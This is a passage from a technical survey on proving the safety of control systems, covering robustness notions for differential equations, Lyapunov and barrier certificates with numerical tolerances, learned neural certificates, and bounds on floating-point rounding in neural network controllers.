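Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, define perturbations on the system itself. Their plant moves according to x′ = p(x), where x′ is the rate of change of the state and p is a polynomial. It starts in a set I and must stay in a safe set S until a fixed time T. Two notions from topology are needed. The interior of S consists of the points with some room around them inside S, and the closure of I is I together with its edge. The paper compares three ways in which a safe system can count as robustly safe:

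- State robustness requires every run from the closure of I to stay in the interior of S the whole time, including at time zero.
- Dynamics robustness requires that, for some ε > 0, every path that starts in I and satisfies ‖x′ − p(x)‖ < ε stays in S.
- Topological robustness requires I to lie within S, and every run from the closure of I to be in the interior of S at all times after zero.

State robustness implies dynamics robustness, which implies topological robustness. Neither implication runs the other way, and two small examples show why.

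The first is a cart on a line, which must keep its position x between −2 and 2. At the start of each cycle, the controller sets the velocity to −1 if x ≥ 1 and to 1 if x ≤ −1, and otherwise picks any velocity from −1 to 1. The cart then moves for at most half a unit of time. To prove it safe for any number of cycles, one shows by induction that a cycle that starts with x in [−2, 2] stays there throughout. (The full condition also bounds the velocity.) Because each cycle starts where the last one ended, the proof has to cover every starting position in [−2, 2], including x = −2, where any shift to the left is unsafe. State robustness therefore fails at time zero and cannot support this proof. The other two notions can, because the cart moves inwards from the edge at once.

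The cart tolerates a velocity error as large as its commanded speed. Let its actual velocity differ from the commanded one by up to e, where e ≤ 1. From just below x = 1, at a commanded velocity of 1, it travels at most (1 + e)/2 before the next decision, so it stays below 2. From x ≥ 1, its velocity is at most −1 + e, so it doesn't move outwards. Unlike the forward-only robot in the first section, the cart can turn back from the edge.

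The second example separates the other two notions. Let x′ = v and v′ = 1, starting from x = 0 and v = 0, with the requirement x ≥ 0 up to time 1. The solution is v = t and x = t²/2, so the system is safe. Now subtract a constant ε from the first equation, so that x′ = v − ε. The position becomes t²/2 − εt, which for every positive ε is negative between time 0 and time 2ε, so the system is not robust in its dynamics. It is topologically robust, because x in the unperturbed solution is positive at every time after zero.

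The violation is small, though, since the position never falls below −ε²/2, which is −0.00005 for ε = 0.01. Whether it occurs at all depends on which equation is perturbed. If x is the position of a mass and v its velocity, then x′ = v holds by definition, and wind can change only the acceleration. With v′ = 1 − ε, the position is (1 − ε)t²/2, and the system stays safe until ε exceeds 1. If v is instead a boat's speed through the water, a current can add a constant to x′ and cause the violation. The same equations can therefore have a safety margin of zero or of 100%, depending on what v stands for.

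Platzer and Qian also describe which perturbations a topologically robust system tolerates. They replace the constant bound ε with εtⁿ. For n = 0 this is dynamics robustness. For n ≥ 1 the bound is zero at the start and grows with time, and each larger n gives a weaker requirement. They prove that a system is topologically robust exactly when it stays safe under such a bound for some n and some ε > 0. The second example meets this condition with n = 1, since it stays safe under a perturbation of size t/4.

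In an inductive proof, time restarts with every control cycle, so the disturbance that topological robustness tolerates would have to vanish each time the controller acts and then build up again. Wind doesn't behave this way, so dynamics robustness with a stated ε is a better match for a physical claim. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems* (Salamati, 2024) models worst-case disturbances with a known bound in the same form, as a set of permitted rates of change. Topological robustness has an advantage in proofs. Platzer and Qian show that differential dynamic logic, a formal system for reasoning about such models, can prove every instance of it over a bounded time, and they know of no comparable result for dynamics robustness.

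### What the 2026 algorithm decides

The same paper gives an approximate decision procedure. Its δ is a function of time that may be zero at time zero but must be positive afterwards. A system is δ-safe if I lies within S and, at each time t, every run from the closure of I is at least δ(t) away from the unsafe states. The algorithm returns either that the system is topologically robust or that it is not δ-safe. If both are true, it may return either answer.

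It runs two searches in parallel, one for a formal proof of robust safety and the other for a starting point and a time at which the run comes closer than δ(t) to the unsafe states. If the system is δ-safe, it is also robust, so a proof exists and the first search finds it. If the system is not δ-safe, the second search finds such a starting point and time.

Proofs exist even when a run starts at the edge of S. If all runs from a closed, bounded starting set enter the interior of S together, then for a short time their distance from the unsafe states at time t is at least tᵏ, for some whole number k. A polynomial approximation with a small enough error can confirm this. After that, the margin is positive, and ordinary numerical bounds complete the proof.

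The 2026 version closely resembles the δ-decidability theorem of Gao and colleagues. Both give two overlapping answers, and in both "safe" is exact. But their 2012 δ is a single number, and on the cart their procedure fails to prove safety whatever the value of δ. It reduces the safety sentence to the minimum of 2 − |x| over all permitted runs, which is 0, at x = −2 and time zero. The computed value always falls below δ/2, so the procedure always reports that the strengthened sentence is false. In the 2026 version, δ(t) can start at zero, which allows the cart to start at the edge, and the answer "safe" comes with a proof that others can check.

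The newer theorem applies only to polynomial differential equations, while the 2012 theorem allows sines, exponentials and any other computable function. To use the newer theorem on a controller with tanh units, one would first have to rewrite the network in polynomial form. The newer theorem also has no bound on running time, and its paper lists more efficient proof procedures as future work.

The 2026 δ has a clearer meaning because it is a distance between states and does not depend on how the inequalities are written. But it does not measure a disturbance. "Not δ-safe" means that some run comes within δ(t) of the unsafe states, which does not show whether a gust could push it the rest of the way. The distance also combines metres with metres per second whenever the state contains both.

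### The choices that fix a perturbation

Anyone who claims that a loop tolerates a perturbation of a given size has to settle several matters before the number means anything.

A safety claim needs to state whether the size of the perturbation is absolute or relative. Suppose that network B's actuator loses a fraction r of each action. The loop becomes x⁺ = (0.9 + 0.3r)x and stays safe until r exceeds one third. Losing a third of the action shifts the next state by 0.1 at x = 1, but by only 0.01 at x = 0.1. A proof for this relative error does not establish safety against a gust that pushes equally hard at every state.

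A perturbation with several components also needs a norm, a rule that combines them into one size. Gao and colleagues use the largest component, as do Roohi and colleagues, while Platzer and Qian use Euclidean length. For a quadcopter with twelve state variables, a bound of 0.01 on each component allows a Euclidean error as large as 0.01 × √12, or about 0.035. A proof that covers Euclidean errors up to 0.01 therefore does not cover many errors that the componentwise bound allows. Either norm also compares metres with radians unless the claimant first divides each component by a meaningful scale, such as the accuracy of the sensor that measures it.

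The claim should say whether the perturbation stays constant or may change during the run. A constant push is the worst case for network B's law, but not for the loop x⁺ = −0.9x + w, which overshoots at every step. Under a constant push of 0.1, this loop settles at about 0.05. If the push reverses direction at every step, the swings grow towards 1, about nineteen times as far. Testing only with a constant push would make the loop look much safer than it is.

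A safety claim should also say whether the components of the perturbation can vary independently. The constants in a weakened formula can vary independently from one equation to the next and from one step to the next. A heavy payload, however, changes every equation that contains the mass in the same proportion for the whole flight. Treating such a structured perturbation as independent errors is safe if the bounds are wide enough, but it may lead us to reject a good controller for failing under combinations that cannot occur, as in the example of the mass whose velocity was not its rate of change of position. Assuming too narrow a structure is more dangerous because it leaves out perturbations that do occur, such as a crosswind.

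Finally, a bound can apply to each step or to the whole run. In the theory of dynamical systems, a run with an error of at most ε at every step is called a pseudo-orbit, and *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022) likens it to a computation that rounds after each step. In *The Pseudo-Reachability Problem for Diagonalisable Linear Dynamical Systems*, D'Costa, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) treat the question of which states such runs can reach as a robust version of reachability, and prove it decidable for diagonalisable linear systems. A bound on the whole run limits the sum of the errors. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.5, Network B's law withstands a push of 0.1 at every step for as long as it runs. If the bound applies to the total, the law withstands 0.55, because the most damaging way to apply that total is in a single push at the first step, which takes the state from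 0.45 to exactly 1.

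## Proving safety for unlimited time with inexact arithmetic

Checking a single step was enough to prove network B's law safe for runs of any length, because no step could lead out of the safe set. Most safe sets lack that property. For example, a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 50 km/h is still in the safe set, but it will hit the wall. The engineer then has to find a smaller set, inside the safe one, that runs cannot leave, and describe it with a function, called a certificate, whose properties a solver can check. The solver then checks a condition on each state at a single instant instead of answering a question about unlimited time, which remains undecidable even with a tolerance.

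### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Suppose the closed loop x′ = f(x) has an equilibrium at the origin, so f(0) = 0. For any smooth function V of the state, the chain rule gives its rate of change along a trajectory as V̇ = ∇V·f(x). We can therefore compute V̇ at any state without solving the differential equation.

V is a Lyapunov function if V(0) = 0, V is positive everywhere else, and V̇ is never positive. Such a function proves that the origin is stable. On the edge of any ball around the origin, V has some smallest value m > 0. Since V is continuous and zero at the origin, it is below m throughout some smaller ball. A run from the smaller ball starts with V below m, and V never rises, so the run never reaches the edge of the larger ball. If V̇ is strictly negative away from the origin, runs that start nearby also converge to it.

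Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the example of a pendulum near its resting position, with angle θ, angular velocity ω and friction b:

θ′ = ω, ω′ = −aθ − bω

V = aθ²/2 + ((bθ + ω)² + ω²)/4, V̇ = −(b/2)(aθ² + ω²)

With friction, V̇ is negative and the pendulum comes to rest. Without friction, V̇ is zero and it swings forever without swinging any wider.

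The proof fails without the condition V(0) = 0. For example, under x′ = x, every run that starts away from the origin goes to infinity, even though V = 1/(1 + x²) is positive and decreases along it. Tan and Platzer found this condition missing from a rule published by Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate in 2020. The functions in that paper were still correct, because the method that generated them guaranteed the condition.

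A barrier function B proves safety instead of stability. The first section gave its form for systems that move in steps. In continuous time, B must be zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling (Ḃ < 0) wherever B = 0. To become unsafe, a run would have to rise through B = 0, which is impossible because B is falling there. A Lyapunov function V can also provide a barrier. If the set where V ≤ c contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, then V − c can serve as B.

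Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, points out that Prajna and Jadbabaie's original 2004 condition, which required only Ḃ ≤ 0 at B = 0, is unsound. For example, take a plant that moves right at constant speed, x′ = 1, and let B = x³. Then Ḃ = 3x² is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds, but the plant still moves from −1 to 1. The inequality therefore has to be strict, and approximate solvers handle strict inequalities poorly.

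### How a tolerance defeats the strict conditions

The plant x′ = −x is clearly stable. With V = x², the rate of change is V̇ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But a delta-complete solver is only certain to confirm that V̇ is negative where −2x² < −δ. With δ = 0.0001, this inequality fails when |x| is below about 0.007. The corresponding inequality for V being positive, x² > δ, fails on a slightly wider interval, where |x| ≤ 0.01. A smaller δ narrows both intervals but never removes them, and δ has to shrink a hundredfold to make them ten times narrower.

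The solver's strictness is justified here. If a constant push w > 0 is added, so that x′ = −x + w, the state settles at w, and V rises whenever x is between 0 and w. The claim that the state returns exactly to the origin therefore fails under any such push, however small. Engineers usually need only the weaker claim that the state ends up within 0.01 of the origin, which holds for any push below 0.01.

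### Epsilon-stability

Tan and Platzer credit the repair to Gao, Kapinski and colleagues, who published it in 2019. Ordinary stability requires that, for every distance τ > 0, runs that start close enough to the origin stay within τ of it. Epsilon-stability requires this only for distances τ of at least ε. The matching certificate, an epsilon-Lyapunov function, uses two balls around the origin, one of radius ε and a smaller one of radius ε′:

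- Outside the larger ball, V is at least α, for some α > 0.
- Inside the smaller ball, V is at most β, for some positive β < α.
- Outside the smaller ball, V̇ is at most −γ, for some γ > 0.

A run that starts in the smaller ball cannot reach the edge of the larger one. Suppose one did, and consider the last moment before then at which it was on the edge of the smaller ball. V was at most β at that moment and at least α when the run reached the edge of the larger ball, so V rose in between. But the run was outside the smaller ball during that time, where V can only fall, which is a contradiction.

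None of the three conditions becomes tight at the origin, and the checker may choose ε′, α, β and γ freely, which leaves room for numerical error. For x′ = −x and V = x², let ε = 0.03 and ε′ = 0.015. V is at least 0.0009 outside the larger ball and at most 0.000225 inside the smaller one, and V̇ is at most −0.00045 outside the smaller one. With α = 0.0007, β = 0.0004 and γ = 0.0003, every condition holds with more than 0.0001 to spare, so the same δ that made the ordinary proof fail is now small enough.

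Very few good certificates fail the epsilon conditions. If V satisfies the ordinary conditions with strict decrease on a closed, bounded region, it also satisfies the epsilon conditions there for every ε. Away from the origin, V and −V̇ are continuous and positive, so each has a positive minimum. These minimums give α and γ, and a small enough inner ball gives β. A function like the one for the frictionless pendulum fails because its V̇ is zero everywhere.

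The engineer gives up any knowledge of behaviour inside the ε-ball. The state may oscillate there for ever. It may also leave the smaller ball repeatedly, though it always returns, since V cannot keep falling at a rate of at least γ. Whether this matters depends on ε and its units. A drone that wanders by a ten-billionth of a metre is hovering for practical purposes, but a centimetre of movement is too much for a surgical tool.

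Two theorems connect the new rule to the solver. The first, soundness, is that if a delta-complete procedure confirms the conditions, they are true and the system is epsilon-stable. The second, relative completeness, is that for every correct epsilon-Lyapunov function there is some δ > 0 such that any procedure with tolerance δ or smaller must confirm it. The completeness is relative because someone must first supply the function. If a check fails, the engineer cannot tell from the failure alone whether δ was too large or the proposed function V was wrong.

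### Barriers with room for error

The same work repairs barriers in two ways. A Type 1 epsilon-barrier moves the line of defence inwards. Every starting state must have B ≤ −ε, and wherever B = −ε, B must fall at some rate of at least γ > 0. Runs then never cross B = −ε, which leaves a belt between −ε and 0 that separates them from the unsafe states. The solver can make small errors without invalidating the proof, as long as the starting states do not touch B = −ε. (If one does, the strengthened condition fails for every δ.)

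A barrier's ε is a value of B, not a distance, so it depends on scaling, as a solver's δ does. Dividing ε by the steepness of B gives the width of the belt in metres.

With a Type 2 barrier, a run that starts with B ≤ −ε may briefly exceed that bound, but B must stay below some −ε* < 0, and after a fixed time T it must satisfy B ≤ −ε′, where ε′ > ε. Safety for unlimited time follows by induction over intervals of length T. If an interval begins with B ≤ −ε, B stays negative throughout it and the next interval also begins with B ≤ −ε. This helps when an engineer knows roughly where the runs go but cannot find an exactly invariant set. In one of the 2019 examples, no set of the chosen form was invariant. Some runs were outside the candidate set at times 0.14 and 0.28, but all were well inside it by time 0.4, and dReal proved the system safe. However, the solver has to follow the differential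 equation over the whole interval, which takes much more computation than evaluating Ḃ at a point.

### What dReal proved

In the 2019 experiments, simulations helped find the certificates, and dReal only checked them. For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, dReal confirmed that a polynomial of degree six is an epsilon-Lyapunov function with ε = 10⁻¹². It also confirmed that the edge of the set where this polynomial is at most 90 is a Type 1 barrier, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴. The set where the polynomial is at most 110 extends past the system's limit cycle, a closed orbit. Runs that start outside this orbit escape, so the edge of the larger set cannot be a barrier.

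The Lyapunov proof for a pendulum with its sine term intact needed δ = 10⁻⁵⁰. The pendulum's Type 1 barriers held at ε = 0.01 for every level between 0.1 and 10. For a simplified jet engine with two variables, dReal used δ = 10⁻²⁰ to prove epsilon-stability at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and confirmed barriers at ε = 0.1. The largest test was a powertrain controller for the air-fuel mixture in a car engine. dReal verified a polynomial barrier of degree up to four for this closed loop, which has two state variables for the engine and two for the controller.

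These values of δ have no physical meaning. They are so small because V is roughly quadratic near the origin, so at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰ V is about 10⁻²⁰, and δ has to be comparable. The quantity to compare with the machine is ε.

Tan and Platzer re-proved the jet engine result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that derives each step from a short list of axioms. Their proof confirmed epsilon-stability at 10⁻¹⁰ without relying on dReal's arithmetic, though some steps needed manual work. They also found that a Lyapunov function published for a six-variable system did not fit the equations printed beside it. The function worked after they corrected one of the equations.

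### When a barrier must exist

If a search finds no barrier, the loop may be unsafe or the search may have been poor. Liu's converse theorem rules out a third explanation, that the loop is robustly safe but has no barrier. Suppose every run of x′ = f(x) + d stays out of the unsafe set, for every disturbance d of size at most D. Then for every smaller bound D′ there is a barrier B that decreases wherever B = 0 under all disturbances of size at most D′.

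The theorem requires the rate f to be locally Lipschitz. The set of states reachable under disturbances up to D must share no points with the unsafe set, even when both sets include their boundaries. Also, either the reachable set must be bounded or f must have a single Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere.

The proof uses the gap between D and D′. Let Ω be the closure of the reachable set, and suppose a run under the smaller bound D′ starts just outside Ω and then moves further away. The unused disturbance, D − D′, is enough to steer a run from inside Ω onto the same path. That run would leave Ω, which is impossible because Ω contains every reachable state. Runs that start near Ω are therefore drawn into it, which makes Ω stable as a set. By a classical theorem, Ω then has a Lyapunov function V, and V − c is a barrier for a suitable constant c.

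An example based on one of Liu's shows why D′ has to be smaller than D. Let x′ = −x + x² + d, with starting states |x| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe states x ≥ 0.6. Under a constant push of d = 0.25, this becomes x′ = (x − 0.5)². The state approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so the system is safe. But a barrier would have to turn positive somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, and x would have to be decreasing there. Under this push x never decreases, so no barrier can tolerate the full 0.25. At d = 0.24 the rate is (x − 0.4)(x − 0.6), which is negative at 0.5, so B = x − 0.5 works, and the slightly smaller bound makes almost no difference in practice.

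*Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2022) extends the result to systems that combine continuous motion with jumps, and to the stronger requirement that runs also reach a target and stay there. Neither theorem provides a way to compute the barrier.

### Learned certificates

No general method finds certificates for nonlinear systems, so researchers train neural networks to serve as certificates. Chang, Roohi and Gao established the approach in 2019 with neural Lyapunov control, which used dReal as its checker. Training penalises a network for violating the certificate conditions at sampled states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a formal check must follow, because a network that meets the conditions at the samples may still violate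 them at states in between. If the checker finds a violation, the state where it occurs is added to the training data, and the training and checking repeat.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, make the check easier by using a ReLU network for V. The network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and on each one V is a linear function plus a constant. Within each region, V is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove it positive. Its gradient is constant there, so the only nonlinearity in V̇ comes from the closed loop. The program lists the regions and processes many at once.

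They compared it with FOSSIL and LyZNet, which both use dReal, and with a two-stage method by Li et al. that uses the network verifier α,β-CROWN. The times below are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve | Neurons per layer (Hyperlyve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 | 8, 8 |
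| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 | 24, 24 |
| Two-joint robot arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 | 14, 14, 14 |
| Epidemic on 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Epidemic on 10 nodes | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 | 8, 8, 8 |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. The epidemic model with ten variables took just over a minute, while the robot arm with four took 53 minutes. The arm's equations are more complicated, and its controller has four layers of 64 neurons.

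All of these checks exclude a small region around the origin, for the reason illustrated by x′ = −x. Yarbrough and colleagues put its radius at 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve, about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and about 10⁻² for LyZNet. They describe their result as asymptotic stability, but because the check excludes this region, it supports only epsilon-stability, with ε larger than the region's radius. A run can leave the region in a direction where V rises slowly. If M is the largest value of V in the region, the run is confined only to the set where V ≤ M, which may be long and thin. The second condition on epsilon-Lyapunov functions controls how far this set can extend.

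For a safety claim, the outer edge of the checked region matters more. Yarbrough and colleagues certify a whole box of states and count this as an advantage over tools that certify a smaller region of attraction, from which runs provably converge. But runs can leave the box. One of their test systems is x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, on the box with both variables between −10 and 10. At the state (10, 5), x₁ increases at a rate of 40, so the run leaves the box at once, and the check does not cover what happens next. A proof that V falls throughout a box only confines runs that start in a set V ≤ c lying entirely inside the box, so an engineer needs to know that set.

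Tolerances can also point the wrong way. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN encloses an expression between linear bounds on a box of states and splits the box if the bounds do not settle the matter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Their introductory example, which they call simplified, requires V(next) − V(x) < ε for a small positive ε. On its own this would allow V to rise by almost ε at every step, and over unlimited time those rises could add up to anything. The accompanying code tests a better condition:

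V(next) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001.

If V is at most 0.00001, its next value is below 0.000009 + 0.000001 = 0.00001, so runs cannot leave that small set, and larger values of V shrink towards 0.00001. The tolerance now means only that runs are proved to converge to a small neighbourhood of the origin instead of the origin itself, provided they stay in the region checked. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the same kind of bounds to barrier functions.

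Few learned certificates come with a stated margin against disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents one that does, with conditions that include an additive disturbance whose permitted size depends on the state. The method worked on six systems, but the computation needed for its check grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

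If a certificate has no stated margin, an engineer can often extract one afterwards, most easily when the certificate is a short formula. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, had language models propose such formulas and solvers check them. With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the method solved 90 of 100 systems with up to eight variables, compared with 41 for a single prompt. (Where a solver could not handle a function such as a sine, the method sometimes replaced it with a Taylor approximation. The proof then covers the original system only if someone also bounds the approximation error.)

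One of their systems has four variables:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5, x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3, x₃′ = −0.5x₃, x₄′ = −0.3x₄

The barrier is B = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25, so B = 0 is a sphere of radius 5 around the resting state. On this sphere, Ḃ is at most −2 × 0.3 × 25 = −15, which it reaches where only x₄ differs from its resting value. A disturbance of Euclidean length r can add at most 2 × 5 × r to Ḃ. The barrier therefore remains valid for every disturbance with r < 1.5, although the proof did not include disturbances.

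This figure is a lower bound on the safety margin. The unsafe states all have x₁ ≥ 9, and no disturbance smaller than 4.5 can push x₁ that far from its resting value of 4.5. The barrier fails at 1.5 because a disturbance of that size on x₄ can carry the state across the sphere at a point far from any unsafe state. A different barrier could prove a larger margin for the same loop.

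## Counting the errors of the network that actually runs

Every result so far for network B has been about its law, u = −0.3x. The machine runs a network that only approximates this law, on a chip that rounds almost every number it computes. Even proofs about the network itself usually treat its inputs, products and sums as exact real numbers. To apply either kind of proof to the machine, an engineer needs a bound on how far the computed action can be from the one in the proof.

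### The difference as a disturbance

Let e(x) be the action that the chip computes at state x minus the action that the proof assumes, and let ε be the largest size of e(x) over the safe set. The plant then moves to f(x, u + e(x)) instead of f(x, u). Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the difference between these two states as a disturbance w:

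x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ L·ε,

where L is the most that the next state can change per unit change in the action. A proof that covers every disturbance up to L·ε therefore covers the network as well, whatever its architecture.

How large may ε be? Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, answer this for linear plants whose matrices vary within known limits. They start from a certificate Ψ that is at most 1 on the safe set and that shrinks by a factor c < 1 at each step under the original law. The network's error adds at most τ·ε, where τ depends on the plant and on Ψ:

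Ψ(next state) ≤ c·Ψ(state) + τ·ε.

If ε is below (1 − c)/τ, the right-hand side is below 1 whenever Ψ(state) ≤ 1, so runs cannot leave the safe set. They settle towards the smaller set where Ψ ≤ τ·ε/(1 − c). *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives a similar threshold for plants with fixed matrices.

In the running example, Ψ(x) = |x| and τ = 1. Network A can therefore differ from its law by less than 0.5, and network B by less than 0.1. With ε = 0.05 and no other disturbance, A's state ends up within about 0.1 of zero and B's within about 0.5.

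This test can reject good networks because it assumes the error pushes in the worst direction at every step. Suppose network B computed −0.45x. At x = 1 it would differ from its law by 0.15, which is over the threshold. But its loop factor would be 0.75 instead of 0.9, so the loop would tolerate larger disturbances than it does under the law.

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) compare two whole runs from the same starting state, one with the network and one with a trusted controller. They split the difference between the two controllers' actions into the network's error in copying the trusted controller along the trusted run, and the network's response to the gap between the runs. So the copying error matters only at states the trusted run visits. They tested the method on a one-joint robot arm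 and on guidance for an Apollo lander.

Alsmeier and colleagues fix ε before they train anything. They copy a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps, often too slowly for small hardware. They first design this controller to withstand a disturbance of L·ε, and then train a network to within ε of it. To leave room for the error, the state predicted n steps ahead must stay inside the limits by a distance of

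(Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1) · L·ε,

where Lₓ is the most that the next state can change per unit change in the present one. This distance can grow quickly. For the plant in the running example, Lₓ = 1.2 and L = 1, so with ε = 0.05 it reaches 1.04 after nine steps, and no state in the safe set is that far from the edge. The formula is so pessimistic because it assumes that nothing corrects the errors along the way. With network B's law correcting them, they never add up to more than 0.5.

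### Rounding as a change in the weights

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits. After each addition or multiplication, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, with a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff. Beuzeville and colleagues prove a backward error theorem for whole networks computed this way. Layer i of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, which can include the biases, and then applies an activation function φᵢ. For any input x, the computed output ŷ of a network with p layers is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights:

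ŷ = φₚ((Wₚ + ΔWₚ) … φ₁((W₁ + ΔW₁)x) …)

|ΔWᵢ| ≤ γₖ|Wᵢ|, where k = n + ℓ/κ and γₖ = ku/(1 − ku).

The inequality applies to each weight separately, and it requires ku < 1. The values of n, ℓ and κ can differ from layer to layer.

For a layer with n inputs, the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, so each product goes through at most n roundings. Each rounding multiplies it by some factor 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. Multiplying each weight by its product's factors and then calculating exactly gives the same sum.

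The other term comes from the activation function, whose computed value has a relative error of at most ℓu. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2 on their system. The activation's condition number,

κ = |zφ′(z)/φ(z)|,

is the factor by which it magnifies a small relative change in its input z. An error of ℓu in its output therefore corresponds to an error of ℓu/κ in its input, and the proof then moves that error into the weights.

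This second term can be much larger than the first. For tanh, κ is close to 1 near z = 0, but about 0.03 at z = 3 and 0.0009 at z = 5, where ℓ/κ is about 2,200. Beuzeville and colleagues recommend computing activations more precisely in this range. This matters less for a controller, because only the action affects the plant. Reproducing the error takes a large change in the weights because tanh is so flat there, but the error in its output is still at most ℓu. Sometimes no change in the weights can reproduce the error. In single precision, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, a value that tanh never takes. The theorem does not account for this because its treatment of activations is accurate only to first order.

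The changed weights also depend on the input, so the chip behaves like a slightly different network at every step. Proving that one nearby network is safe would therefore not be enough.

For a layer with 256 inputs, the matrix product alone contributes these relative changes to the weights:

| Format | u | Worst case, nu/(1 − nu) | Probabilistic, λ√n·u with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (32 bits) | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000015 | 0.000001 |
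| Half precision (16 bits) | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 2⁻⁸ | no valid bound | 0.06 |

In bfloat16, nu is exactly 1, so the condition for the worst-case bound fails. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the expression (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 instead, which is valid for every n. Here it equals 1.71, enough to reverse the sign of every weight, so it is no more useful. (These figures assume that the chip also adds in the stated format. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision, which avoids most of the error.)

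The probabilistic column assumes that rounding errors are random with mean zero, so they partly cancel and their total grows with √n instead of n. The column shows only the leading term. For a single product, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). At λ = 1, the value that Beuzeville and colleagues use in their experiments, this expression is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Covering all 65,536 weights of a 256-by-256 layer with 99% probability requires a λ of about 5.7, which raises the half-precision figure from 0.008 to 0.045. Even then, the guarantee covers only one evaluation, and a controller may evaluate its network a hundred times a second. Ordinary rounding is also deterministic, so a loop that keeps returning to the same state makes the same error each time.

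λ = 1 described typical errors well. Beuzeville and colleagues ran networks in single precision and treated double precision as exact. They could not compute the true backward error, so they used a linear approximation. For one-layer tanh networks with random positive weights, the probabilistic bound matched the measured error almost exactly. With random weights centred on zero, the bound was too high, and a refined bound that does not grow with n fitted better. It also fitted better on a fully connected network trained to classify images of clothing.

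A convolutional network trained on the same images had about a tenth of the backward error but a similar forward error. Its condition number was therefore about ten times larger, which means it was more sensitive to errors. None of these networks was used as a controller.

### From the weights to the action

A closed loop needs ε in units of the action. One way to get it is to multiply the backward error by the network's condition number, but this is accurate only to first order. The alternative is to follow the error forwards. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) does so by induction: a bound on the relative error entering a layer gives a bound on the error leaving it. Murray's version uses absolute errors. If D is the bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

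α·D + β,

where α is roughly the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector and β covers the layer's own rounding. If each layer can double an error, one made in the first of ten layers can grow 512-fold by the end. *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds of this kind grow exponentially with depth.

Murray confirms that, because of rounding, a verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can certify a property that the deployed network does not have. An engineer can either verify the arithmetic that the chip performs or add a bound on the chip's rounding error to the exact proof.

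*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies the first option, in which software verification tools check the network's code. Earlier attempts to apply such tools to neural networks had given mixed results. In one of the paper's examples, the activation function SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version sometimes does, so a proof that relies on the function never decreasing can fail on the chip.

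Murray takes the second option for image and data classifiers. The exact check requires the winning class to lead by more than any permitted change in the input can remove. Murray's check also requires the lead to exceed the worst rounding error at the given input plus the worst over all permitted inputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits in single precision, the share of test images with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For one that classifies colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though comparing the network with a double-precision run raised it to 33.0%. The method certified nothing in half precision. It also excludes tanh and sigmoid, because the theory does not yet include the rounding errors from computing them.

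### From a proof to fixed-point code

Teuber and colleagues choose the error bound first and then generate code that meets it. They start with a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that these actions keep the system safe for unlimited time. A network that always picks a permitted action is safe, so it does not have to imitate any particular control law.

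An output error may turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. The paper models this as a game in which Demon chooses the actions and Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. Despite the names, Demon is the player trying to keep the system safe. The envelope is robust if Demon can always win. A sufficient condition is that, in every state covered by the safety proof and for every sensor error, some permitted action stays permitted whatever the output error. An algorithm can decide this condition because it involves only real arithmetic. If the condition fails, the envelope may still be robust, because the failure may concern a state that the system never reaches.

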